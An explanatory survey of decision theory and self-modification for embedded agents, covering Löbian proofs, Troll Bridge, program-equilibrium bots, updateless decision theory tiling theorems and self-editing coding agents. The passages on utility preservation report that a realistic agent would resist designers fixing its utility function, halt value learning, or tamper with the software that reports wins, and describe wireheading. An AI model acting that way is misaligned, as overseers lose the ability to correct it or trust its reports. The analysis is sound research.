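The chicken rule blocks the argument for P at its first step. Even if P has a proof, the agent takes the $5 only if the rule has not already made it take the $10. To exclude that case, F would have to prove that the search for a proof of "A ≠ 10" fails. F cannot prove this for an unlimited search, and for a limited one the proof generally has to go through the search, which makes it very long.

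If F is consistent, the rule also prevents the agent from finding two different values for one action. If F proved both "if A = 10, then U = 10" and "if A = 10, then U = 0", it would also prove A ≠ 10, which the rule prevents. So once the agent can prove what taking the $10 really pays, F cannot also prove a spurious value for it.

This protection depends on the consistency of F, which the agent cannot prove. If F were inconsistent, the agent would take whichever action it checked first, however bad. The search for proofs of "A ≠ a" must also cover longer proofs than the search for consequences, because a proof that combines two statements about the $10 is longer than the proof of either statement. And the rule supplies no new facts about the world, so it can't help with an action whose real consequences are too hard to prove.

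The chicken rule has another drawback for an agent that builds successors. Suppose the successor can erase its own memory. If F is consistent, the rule ensures that F has no proof, within the successor's search limit, that the successor won't do this. A predecessor that reasons in F and searches no further therefore can't prove it either. If the predecessor added Con(F) to F as an axiom, it could at least prove that the chicken rule will never apply.

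### The troll under the bridge

Sam Eisenstat's Troll Bridge problem tests how agents reason about their own possible inconsistency. An agent can cross a bridge or wade through a stream. It gets 10 for crossing safely and 0 for wading. If it crosses and F is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. Suppose F is PA, so the bridge is in fact safe.

Take an idealized agent that can search all the proofs in F. It crosses if F proves that crossing yields 10, and otherwise it takes the stream. F can reason as follows:

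1. Suppose F proves "if the agent crosses, U = −10", and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if F proves "if the agent crosses, U = 10". Together the two statements imply that the agent does not cross, so F proves that it does not cross.
3. F can also check the proof that made the agent cross, so F proves that it does cross. F is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.

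So F proves that if "crossing yields −10" has a proof, then crossing yields −10. By Löb's theorem, F proves that crossing yields −10. If F is consistent, it cannot also prove that crossing yields 10, so the agent takes the stream.

The proof only shows what would follow *if* the agent crossed, and a consistent PA can prove every step. It is therefore not worthless just because it passes through the inconsistency of PA.

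The agent's choice to take the stream is understandable, because the bridge is safe only if F is consistent, and an agent that acts only on proofs cannot establish that. But the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode looks wrong, because it seems to imply that stepping onto the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

An agent that uses probabilities can also refuse to cross, even though crossing would seem to be worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98 if it thought F was 99.9 percent likely to be consistent. Suppose the agent gives probability 1 to whatever F proves, takes the action with the highest expected utility, and follows a chicken rule of taking any action to which it gives probability 0. Suppose also that the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule. If F proved that crossing yields −10, the agent would expect −10 from crossing and 0 from the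 stream, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, and then the bridge would explode. Löb's theorem applies again, so the agent becomes certain of the explosion and refuses to cross, even if the explosion would lower its utility by only a millionth of a unit.

Some people defend the agent by arguing that an observer who had read its program and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to suspect that F was inconsistent and to expect an explosion. On this view, the agent merely knows what kind of agent it is. This defense is fairly persuasive for the agent that acts only on proofs, but less so for the agent that uses probabilities, which had no independent reason to think crossing was foolish.

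A chess player could make a similar mistake. Suppose she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only a poor player would do that, and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, so the plan would fail. Her argument is circular if her only reason for thinking the move is bad is that she expects to bungle the moves after it.

Others think the problem is unfair, since the troll punishes a style of reasoning and someone could design a troll against any style. A learning agent that proves nothing would also do badly if the troll blew up the bridge whenever the agent crossed as an experiment. But that agent would cross if it started out optimistic enough, while the agent that respects proofs ends up pessimistic however optimistic it was at first.

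The agent could perhaps stop thinking before it finds the harmful proof. But the proof is short, so it would have to stop before it had thought much about anything else.

### When Löb's theorem helps

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent makes a sentence true by acting on a proof of it. The same effect can help two programs cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so under standard game theory both should defect.

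Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then adding a single comment to one copy would end the cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

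It isn't obvious what two FairBots do. Each seems to wait for the other, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection look possible. Write C₁ for "the first FairBot cooperates" and C₂ for "the second FairBot cooperates":

1. By the programs' code, if PA proves C₁, then C₂, and if PA proves C₂, then C₁.
2. If PA proves "C₁ and C₂", it proves each of them separately.
3. So if PA proves "C₁ and C₂", then C₁ and C₂ are both true.
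4. PA can prove line 3, so by Löb's theorem it proves "C₁ and C₂".

Vladimir Slepnev first showed that each FairBot finds its proof and cooperates. The two programs can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different formal systems.

The good result depends on which proofs the designers tell the program to look for. A program could instead defect if it proves that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperate. By the same argument, two copies of this program would defect.

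FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided its formal system is sound. Consistency is not enough. Suppose a FairBot uses PA plus the negation of Con(PA), and its opponent cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent. The FairBot proves that the opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates, but the opponent defects and gets the payoff of 3. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also assumes soundness to conclude that two FairBots cooperate, but that conclusion only requires each FairBot to find its proof.

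FairBot gets 2 against a program that always cooperates, when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore add a second condition to make PrudentBot. PrudentBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and PA with Con(PA) proves that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the program that always cooperates. The second condition needs the stronger system because FairBot defects against a program that always defects only after failing to find a proof, and PA cannot prove that such a search will fail.

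These programs search without limit. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives a version that a computer could run, in which FairBot considers only proofs of up to k characters. He reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such programs would do, and all of them wrongly expected at first that neither program would find a proof and both would defect. That happens if k is too small for the necessary proofs, but the programs cooperate if k is large enough.

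Critch's theorem concerns a statement p(k) that depends on a number k, and a computable function f that grows fast enough. Suppose F proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then F proves p(k) for every k beyond some threshold. For the FairBots, p(k) is "two FairBots with search limit k cooperate". He extends the result to pairs of different programs, as long as each cooperates on finding a proof that the other will and allows enough extra search for a longer opponent. The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its size.

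This gives an agent a reason to modify itself before the game begins. Against a FairBot, an agent that always defects gets 1, but it gets 2 if it first turns itself into a PrudentBot.

### Estimates and experiments

An agent could instead act on the estimates of a logical inductor. It would calculate the expected utility conditional on taking each action, then choose the action with the highest. Garrabrant applies this to a series of five-and-ten problems, one for each day, in which the agent is not guaranteed to learn to take the $10.

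The trouble comes from how the market prices a conditional claim. A bet on what the $10 bill will yield is called off if the agent takes the $5. Suppose some traders push the estimate for the $10 bill down to $3. The agent then takes the $5, the bets are called off, and the traders lose nothing by being wrong, so the same thing can happen every day after that.

Making the agent slightly unsure of its own actions doesn't remove the problem. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that nearly always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent expects going right to turn out badly because a damaged agent would do other foolish things. If it goes left only for this reason, it has learned nothing about the road on the right.

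A better remedy is to make the agent experiment. Suppose that on a random 1 percent of days it tosses a coin to decide which bill to take. Then some bets on the $10 bill go ahead, and a trader who sold a claim to the bill's value for $3 loses $7. If the agent learns to take the $10 on all other days, the experiments cost it only 2.5 cents a day on average.

The agent must not be able to predict when it will experiment, or it could treat those days as a special case and ignore the results. One way to prevent such predictions is to have the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. This is a form of the chicken rule.

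Even so, an experiment may mislead the agent. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. The agent might gain from a random theft, because the interviewer can't foresee it or may forgive a single lapse, but it would lose the job if its policy were to steal. The experiment only shows the result of stealing unpredictably, while the agent needs to know the result of stealing as a policy. Random trials are also a poor way to judge self-modifications that the agent can't reverse.

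### Testing whatever promises more

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, describes an agent that needs neither forced random experiments nor an estimate for every action it doesn't take. The agent faces an endless series of decisions, each with a finite set of options and a reward between 0 and 1. For each decision, it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also has a list of hypotheses, each a program that recommends an option and promises a reward.

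A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its advice, and the total shortfall between its promises and the rewards in those tests must grow without limit.

In a series of five-and-ten problems, let the $5 be worth 0.5 and the $10 be worth 1. An agent that always takes the $5 and estimates 0.5 meets the first condition. But every test of the hypothesis that recommends the $10 and promises 1 yields a reward of 1, so the agent may estimate less than 1 only finitely many times. After that, the first condition requires its average reward to approach 1, so it must take the $10 nearly all the time. The pessimistic bets that trapped the previous agent do no lasting harm, because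 this agent has to test a hypothesis that promises more.

Oesterheld and his coauthors build such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an action and bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The agent takes the highest bidder's recommendation, and that bidder pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 for taking the $5 receives only 0.5, so it loses 0.4 each time it wins and soon can't afford to bid that much. To give every hypothesis further chances, the agent hands out an allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) to the ith hypothesis in round n. Each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount in total, but the allowance per round shrinks toward zero, so failed hypotheses win less and less often.

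This also works in a problem that an agent with perfect foresight cannot solve. One option always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew both rewards in advance would always prefer the option it was not going to take. Learning theorists often judge an agent by its regret, which is how much more reward another option would have given. Taking the first option has a regret of 0.5 every time, but taking the second gives a reward of 0. The inductive agent learns to take the first option nearly always, because it counts only rewards it has received.

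The general guarantee covers any series of decisions in which a fast program can identify an option and a reward that the option is sure to provide. In the limit, the agent's average reward is at least the average of those guaranteed rewards. If the options' rewards instead look random to any program as fast as the agent, a similar result holds with their expected reward in place of the guaranteed reward.

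These guarantees don't cover any particular decision, and they have no deadline. The agent may take the $5 a billion times first, and may keep taking it forever, though less and less often. It also has to run slightly longer than the hypotheses it tests, so it can't test every program that is as slow as itself.

A more serious limit for an agent that rewrites itself is that the theory counts only the reward from the present decision, not its effects on later ones. A rewrite that loses a day of deliveries but saves an hour every day afterward would look harmful, unless the designers included the later savings in that day's reward. And if a rewrite destroys the agent, there are no further rounds in which it can learn from the mistake.

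Two such agents that repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma can learn to cooperate almost all the time, even though neither considers future rounds. They can also settle on other patterns, including ones close to mutual defection, as long as each gets an average payoff of at least 1, which it could guarantee on its own. Two FairBots, by contrast, are certain to cooperate if they have enough time to search.

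### What would have happened otherwise

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) named logical counterfactuals as a promising path for research. Researchers still do not agree on what makes a logical counterfactual correct.

The right answer to the five-and-ten problem looks obvious from outside, because designers can replace the agent with one that takes the $10 and see what it gets. This requires them to have already divided the world into the agent and everything else, and an embedded agent isn't given that division. *Embedded Agency* considers the possibility that there are no correct counterfactuals and that agents simply invent them. This would not explain how real agents manage to take the $10.

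One proposal is to judge an agent's expectations only by the actions it actually takes. An agent that had safely crossed many similar bridges could still expect 10 from crossing, even if it could prove that crossing yields −10. Defenders of the proposal point out that every approach that ties expectations to what F can prove about an action is vulnerable to the troll. Critics worry about an agent that relies on an estimate it can refute, and ask what other proofs it would ignore. The defenders answer that the proof refutes the estimate only if "if I cross, U = −10" describes what crossing would bring about, which is what the two sides dispute.

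People rarely get stuck like this. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may feel that she would have to be blind to take the $5. The thought is odd but harmless, because it gives her no reason to take the $5 instead. An agent already taking the $5 may hold an equally odd belief about the $10, and that belief keeps it from taking the $10 and finding out whether the belief is true.

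## When will an agent keep its way of deciding, and when will it replace it?

A decision rule can recommend its own replacement before a problem begins, even if the agent would follow the rule without making any mistakes. For instance, an agent that always defects does better against a FairBot if it first turns itself into a PrudentBot. Newcomb's problem is the best-known example.

### Newcomb's problem

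A predictor puts $1,000 in a transparent box. It then reads the agent's program to predict whether the agent will take only an opaque box or both boxes. If it expects the agent to take only the opaque box, it puts $1,000,000 inside. Otherwise, it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent then chooses. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent takes the action that causes the best result. When the agent chooses, the $1,000,000 is already in the opaque box or it isn't. Either way, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more, so a CDT agent takes both. It gets 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 on average, while an agent that takes only the opaque box averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

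Suppose the CDT agent hears about the game a day before the predictor reads its program. Rewriting itself to take only the opaque box will probably cause the predictor to fill that box, so CDT recommends the rewrite, which gains $979,000 on average. Demski and colleagues consider a rule inconsistent, in a sense, if it recommends switching to another rule, as CDT does here.

The rewrite fixes only part of the problem. If another predictor read the program before the rewrite, nothing the agent does now can change what is in that predictor's box, so CDT gives it no reason to take one box in that game. Its successor will therefore take one box only when the predictor read the program after the rewrite, and will otherwise take both. The successor may not choose to change itself again, even though it will still average $11,000 in the older games.

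An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) takes the action that would be the best news. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it contains $1,000,000, so an EDT agent does that and doesn't need the rewrite. But in other problems, it too has a reason to rewrite itself.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov described one of these problems, counterfactual mugging, in 2009. Omega, a predictor that is never wrong, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100 only if the agent would have paid after heads. The agent knows all of this.

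If the coin lands heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent following CDT or EDT will refuse. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so an agent following either theory would want to rewrite itself to pay.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in the same year, removes the need for the rewrite. A UDT agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before making the observation. Even after seeing heads, it calculates expected utility with the probabilities it had at the start, so it pays. The same reasoning supports Alice's policy of never showing her card. UDT also makes threats credible, because the agent retaliates if the commitment to do so was worth making. A CDT or EDT agent may want a rival to believe that it will retaliate, but once the rival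 has attacked, it backs down because retaliating would only hurt it.

One may object that the agent pays $10 for nothing, since the coin has already landed heads. Demski and colleagues suggest thinking of UDT as maximizing the total welfare of one's possible selves, so that one self gives up $10 for another to get $100. This will not persuade someone who cares only about the self that exists. Still, before the toss, an agent that cares only about its situation after the toss has a reason to change itself so that it no longer cares only about that.

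UDT does not ignore evidence in general. Suppose Omega's coin may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely at the start, and some practice tosses suggest that it lands heads 95 percent of the time. UDT's advice now depends on how Omega makes its prediction:

- After tails, Omega may consider what the agent would have done having seen these particular practice tosses. Paying is then worth 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50, so the agent refuses. It pays only when the probability of heads is below 10/11.
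- Omega may instead pay the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all the practice tosses it might have seen. Paying after these tosses then raises the chance of a reward whenever the coin lands tails, which over all possible biases happens half the time. For each time the agent sees such tosses, this policy costs $9.50 on average but brings in $50, so the agent pays.

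### Two buttons and two versions of UDT

Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time. In 2010 he pointed out that an agent using it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an experimenter asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

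Suppose the agent is 90 percent sure that it presses red on the other occasion. Pressing red is then worth 0.9 × $5 = $4.50, and pressing green is worth 0.1 × $10 = $1. By this reasoning, it presses red both times. It gets $5, and its belief about itself was correct. This happens whenever it thinks the chance of red on the other occasion is above two thirds.

Now suppose the agent can also rewire itself during the first choice so that it will press green at the second, and that erasing its memory doesn't undo the rewiring. Pressing green and rewiring itself is worth $10, so UDT 1.0 recommends that the agent modify itself.

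Dai's corrected version, UDT 1.1, chooses a response to every possible observation in a single calculation. It compares the four policies for the two presses, finds that pressing green both times is worth the most, and needs no rewiring. But the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of possible observations. With 100 possible observations and two actions for each, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

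### A model of self-modification

A way of deciding is said to tile if an agent that uses it is not motivated to remove it from its later selves. Demski and colleagues prove that both versions of UDT tile under certain assumptions. In their model, a policy is a table that lists an action for each observation, which includes the agent's memory. Some actions are self-modifying and overwrite particular lines of the table. Each of these has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the table unchanged. For example, a robot that can solder a new wire into its own circuits can also pretend to solder one.

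Suppose the delivery agent has this policy:

| Observation | Action in the table | What the agent outwardly does |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, soldering iron on the bench | Solder a wire that forces the hill road on a "flood" reading | Appear to solder |
| Gauge reads "flood" | River road | Hill road |
| Gauge reads "dry" | River road | River road |

The last column is the effective policy, found by replacing each self-modifying action with its counterpart, writing the changes that action would have made into the table, and repeating until no self-modifying actions are left. The model assumes that modifications never fail and that this process always ends with a single answer, which excludes endless loops of modifications and modifications that contradict each other.

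Theorem 1 shows that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. It requires one further assumption, policy fairness, under which two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Any policy that includes a self-modification has an effective policy that includes none and produces the same outward behavior. By fairness, the two have the same expected utility, so for every policy that modifies the agent, an equally good one leaves it unchanged.

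Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent settles every response in one calculation, so it never has to trust a decision it hasn't made yet. The Vingean principle requires that kind of trust.

UDT 1.0 does leave later decisions open, but the button game shows that it can want to modify itself, so a theorem about it has to exclude such games. Theorem 2 excludes them by assuming policy coordination. This condition requires that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, the agent judges each action in it to be at least as good as the corresponding action in the actual policy. The button game violates this because pressing green both times is better overall, but the agent judges each green press to be worse than red.

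To prove Theorem 2, suppose UDT 1.0 strictly prefers soldering to every action that leaves it unmodified. By fairness, its effective policy is exactly as good overall as its actual one. By coordination, the agent judges pretending, the corresponding action in the effective policy, to be at least as good as soldering. This contradicts the strict preference.

The proof uses the coordination assumption only once, to conclude that pretending is at least as good as soldering. The theorem was supposed to establish this, so the assumption already contains nearly the whole conclusion. Demski and colleagues make much the same criticism, writing that the agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good.

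### Trusting a choice before making it

Theorem 3 replaces this assumption with several narrower ones, so that the agent's trust comes from reasoning about its own decision rule. Suppose the delivery agent is deciding what to do tonight, and one of its options would fix its response to a particular gauge reading tomorrow. The assumptions are:

- Limited self-modification: each self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification.
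- Fine-grained fairness: soldering in a response is worth the same as pretending to solder, given that the agent would make that response anyway.
- Faith in joint argmax: the agent considers every pair of an action tonight and a response tomorrow. If it supposes only that tomorrow's response will be the one from the best pair, without knowing which response that is, it expects at least as much utility as the best pair offers.
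- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the response that looks best on its own tomorrow is also the one from the best pair.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0, though it need not know what it will choose.

The proof shows that soldering is worth no more than the best ordinary action tonight:

1. Soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder, given that the new response is already in place. This is fine-grained fairness.
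2. That is worth no more than the best pair of an ordinary action tonight and any response tomorrow.
3. The best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action tonight, given that tomorrow's response will be "whichever one belongs to the best pair". This is faith in joint argmax.
4. By action coordination, the agent can replace that description with "whichever response UDT 1.0 chooses".
5. The agent already knows that it will choose by UDT 1.0, so this condition adds nothing. What remains is the value of the best ordinary action tonight.

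Faith in joint argmax requires the agent to know how good its choice of road will be tomorrow, though not which road it will take. Suppose it works out tonight that the hill road is worth 9.5 on a certain reading, but it has not yet evaluated the river road. If it expects its choice on that reading to be worth only 9.2, it will want to solder in the hill road now. The assumption excludes this case. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

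An agent can also satisfy the assumption by overrating its future choices. If it expects 10 from a choice that will actually bring 0, it sees no reason to solder anything, so it keeps its rule.

Assuming action coordination still rules out the button game, where red looks best on its own but green belongs to the best pair. The theorem therefore doesn't show that UDT 1.0 can overcome its coordination problems. It improves on Theorem 2 because the conclusion no longer follows in one step from assuming that such problems are absent.

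### What fairness excludes

A world is fair if it treats agents differently only because of what they do. Punishing an agent for being written in C++ rather than Python, for example, would be unfair. Some fairness assumption is unavoidable, because a world could otherwise reward agents for modifying themselves, and any sensible agent would then do so.

But fairness also excludes some ordinary reasons for self-modification, such as becoming faster. The request-answering machine in an earlier section gained by deleting a useless loop. In this model, looking up an action in the table takes no time. If the timing of an answer isn't part of the agent's behavior, deleting the loop gains nothing. If it is, answering sooner is just another action in the table, and the agent can choose it without changing its program.

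An agent might also modify itself to make a commitment that others can check. A rival might be able to see a soldered wire but be unable to work out from an unmodified program whether the agent would retaliate, so the wire would deter the rival when the program alone would not. The model rules this out by assuming that outsiders can't tell real soldering from pretended soldering and respond only to what the agent would do. This assumption holds for Omega but would not hold for most rivals.

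Under these theorems, the agent has no strict preference for self-modification, so its way of deciding is stable, but this doesn't mean that the agent is good or getting better. If the delivery agent starts out certain that the river never floods, it judges every change by that mistaken belief, so it can satisfy all the theorems' assumptions and keep taking the worse road forever. The theorems also don't rule out self-modification when the agent is indifferent.

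Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches. The proof of Theorem 3 uses expected values inside other expected values, so the agent needs probabilities about its own probabilities. The 2013 scheme by Christiano and coauthors could make these consistent, but no practical program could run it. The restriction to changing one response at a time is also severe. Demski and colleagues expect a better theorem could relax it, though perhaps not completely for an agent that learns from experience, because such an agent never finishes observing the consequences of a permanent change.

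### Logical inductors and self-trust

A realistic theorem would have to cover an agent with limited computing power. Before the 2025 results, researchers had proved a limited tiling theorem for an agent that decides using a logical inductor. The agent chooses between two actions on each of infinitely many days, and a known formula gives the utility of every sequence of actions. Each day, it estimates the utility of both actions and takes the one with the higher estimate. It also considers letting another program make its choices for the next few days. By the theorem, for any fixed number of days handed over, the agent eventually expects to gain nothing by doing this.

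This proof also requires the agent to trust its own choices. In the limit, it must expect as much from "whatever I choose" as from the action that looks best, even if another program made the agent's last few choices.

Several obstacles prevented a more general result:

- The utility formula depends only on the agent's actions, so the world cannot respond to a prediction of them. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent learns to take both boxes. The model therefore leaves out the cases in which an agent has most reason to change its rule.
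- The other program must choose its actions without looking at the world or at the inductor's prices. The agent can then work out all of that program's choices in advance, but it learns nothing about whether to trust a program that it can't simulate.
- Trust over more days requires more of the agent's estimates to be nearly right at the same time. Each one becomes accurate eventually, but if the list grows every day, there may never be a day when all of them are accurate enough.
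- The agent gets no evidence about a rewrite that it never makes, just as it gets none about a $10 bill that it never takes.

Combining UDT with logical induction raises further problems, because UDT relies on the agent's original probabilities and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. An agent that honored every commitment its earliest self would have made might be acting on nonsense. Demski and colleagues would like the agent to use what it has since worked out unless it has a good reason not to, as in the version of Omega's game where the practice tosses count. It is not yet clear how to do this.

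It is also unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. One answer is the full list of the agent's current beliefs. But an inductor has no probability today for a sentence that states all its probabilities on a later day, because that sentence is far longer than any it considers today. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that handles such sentences. Demski and Martín Soto built a version of UDT on logical induction in 2023, but it was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

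An unreviewed note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims that an agent that learns by testing hypotheses does not need the strong form of faith, because the error in its estimates averages out to zero over time. The proposed theorems still allow each modification to change only one response, and the agent can reach the best overall policy only if certain choices are independent or it keeps experimenting forever.

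According to his profile at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, Abram Demski now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory. He is studying agents that update on their observations in the usual way. He represents human scientific and philosophical progress with one logical inductor and progress in AI with another, and asks when the first should trust the second.

### Which agents keep their utility functions?

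An agent might keep its decision rule but replace its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that whether it does so depends on how it evaluates its future. In the paper's model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will have at the next step. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less.

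Suppose the delivery agent earns 0.6 a day and each day counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. If it carries on, its total is 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 6. It could instead finish today's deliveries and install a utility function that gives every outcome a score of 1. From tomorrow it would then stay in the garage, earning nothing by its original utility function. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent, which would evaluate this change as follows:

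| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of no change | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have then | 6 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because it tries to maximize its later selves' utility, as measured by whatever utility function they will then have. A chess program of this kind might discover that entering a certain command instead of a move gives it a utility function that always returns 1. It would enter the command and then have no reason to try to win at chess.

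The ignorant agent doesn't realize that the change will affect what it does, so it is indifferent. Designers who treat an agent as separate from its world typically build agents like this. Such agents may damage themselves by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its own computer.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by that function in the situations that actually arise. An optimal agent would not switch to a policy that would choose badly after some possible observation. Because that observation has some chance of occurring, switching would have a lower expected utility than keeping the present policy. The agent may still adopt a policy that would behave badly in situations that never come up.

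Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent will not modify itself if it requires a strict gain to do so. Everitt and colleagues point out that an ignorant agent could also meet this condition, which only requires settling ties in favor of no change. Their theorem covers a realistic agent however it settles ties.

The theorem applies to an agent that plans perfectly and knows what each modification would do. The agent's next observation must also depend only on its outward actions, never on its modifications. This excludes a predictor that reads the rewritten program, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the case of a CDT agent that changes its decision rule before Newcomb's problem because it still wants the money.

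Preserving a utility function can also prevent improvement. If the designers made a mistake in it, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If they intended the utility function to change as the agent learned more about what they wanted, the agent will want to stop the learning. The agent may also remove the random experiments that would keep it from getting stuck with the $5 bill, since each experiment lowers its expected utility. The theorem also protects only the utility function, so the chess program could still tamper with the software that reports who has won.

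### Agents that predict themselves

A realistic agent has to know how it will act after each change. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows how an agent could learn to predict its own actions. The agent assigns a probability to each of many possible "universes", which are complete descriptions of how the agent and everything around it behave. It updates these probabilities after each observation and each action it takes.

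The main result about prediction is that if the agent gives the actual universe any probability above zero, then with probability 1 its predictions converge to the truth, both for what it will observe and for what it will do. This holds even if the world changes or contains other agents that are learning.

The condition is hard to meet because the actual universe contains the agent, whose behavior depends on its own initial probabilities. If the designers add the agent's actual behavior to a list that lacks it, the agent's probabilities change, and its behavior may then change to something else the list lacks. They need a list that already includes the behavior the agent will have when it uses that list. The paper constructs such lists with reflective oracles and with a new idealized predictor, so the result doesn't provide a program that a real agent could run.

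An agent can improve by predicting its own behavior, without changing its decision rule. Suppose it plans two steps ahead and assumes that afterward it will act as it usually does. As it learns that it usually plans two steps ahead, it predicts that it will do so later too, so its plan covers about four steps, and eventually more. Under further assumptions, its choices converge to those of an agent that plans perfectly over an endless future. Everitt and colleagues would not count this as self-modification, because a single rule determines how the agent responds to its growing experience.

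An agent that predicts itself can still have reason to change how it decides. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* follow a form of evidential decision theory. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, so both get 2 instead of 1. But it also updates on everything it sees. In counterfactual mugging, it would refuse to pay once the coin had landed heads, so it would have a reason to rewrite itself before the toss if it could.

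## Can tests take the place of proofs?

An agent could try out a rewrite and keep it if the results are good. This test needs no axioms about the environment and no proof that the successor's reasoning is sound, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise. It can also accept rewrites that are improvements even when F cannot prove that they are. But the results describe only the cases the agent tried, and a bad rewrite may pass by luck.

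Suppose the delivery agent, which earns 9.5 a day on the hill road, tries the river road for ten days. It earns 10 there on a dry day but averages 9, because the river road floods one day in ten. If floods are independent, there is a 35 percent chance that all ten days are dry, and the agent would then switch to the worse road. A trial of 100 days reduces the chance of this mistake to about 2 percent, but over those days the agent can expect to earn about 50 units less than it would on the hill road.

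### A coding agent that edits its own code

A coding agent combines a language model, which produces text and code, with ordinary software that gives the model instructions and tools and runs the code it writes. Since that software is also code, the agent can edit it. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), an early system called Gödel Agent replaced parts of its own program while it was running.

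Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, keep every working version of the agent in an archive. They gave up on proof because the effect of a change depends on how the model responds to it. A testing tool that helps in one setting, for instance, may confuse the model in another. Starting with a single simple agent, their system repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
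2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at benchmark tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40 percent of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

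The gate in step 4 is therefore easy to pass, and the scores mostly determine which agents have offspring. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, so a gate that required every agent to improve on its parent would have ended that line.

The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from real Python projects that human reviewers had judged solvable. After 80 iterations and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks in the staged test, compared with 20.0 percent for the first agent. Both used the same unchanged language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), so the improvement came from the code around it. The first agent, for example, could only view or replace whole files, while later ones could view selected lines and replace particular pieces of text. Some also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose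 the best.

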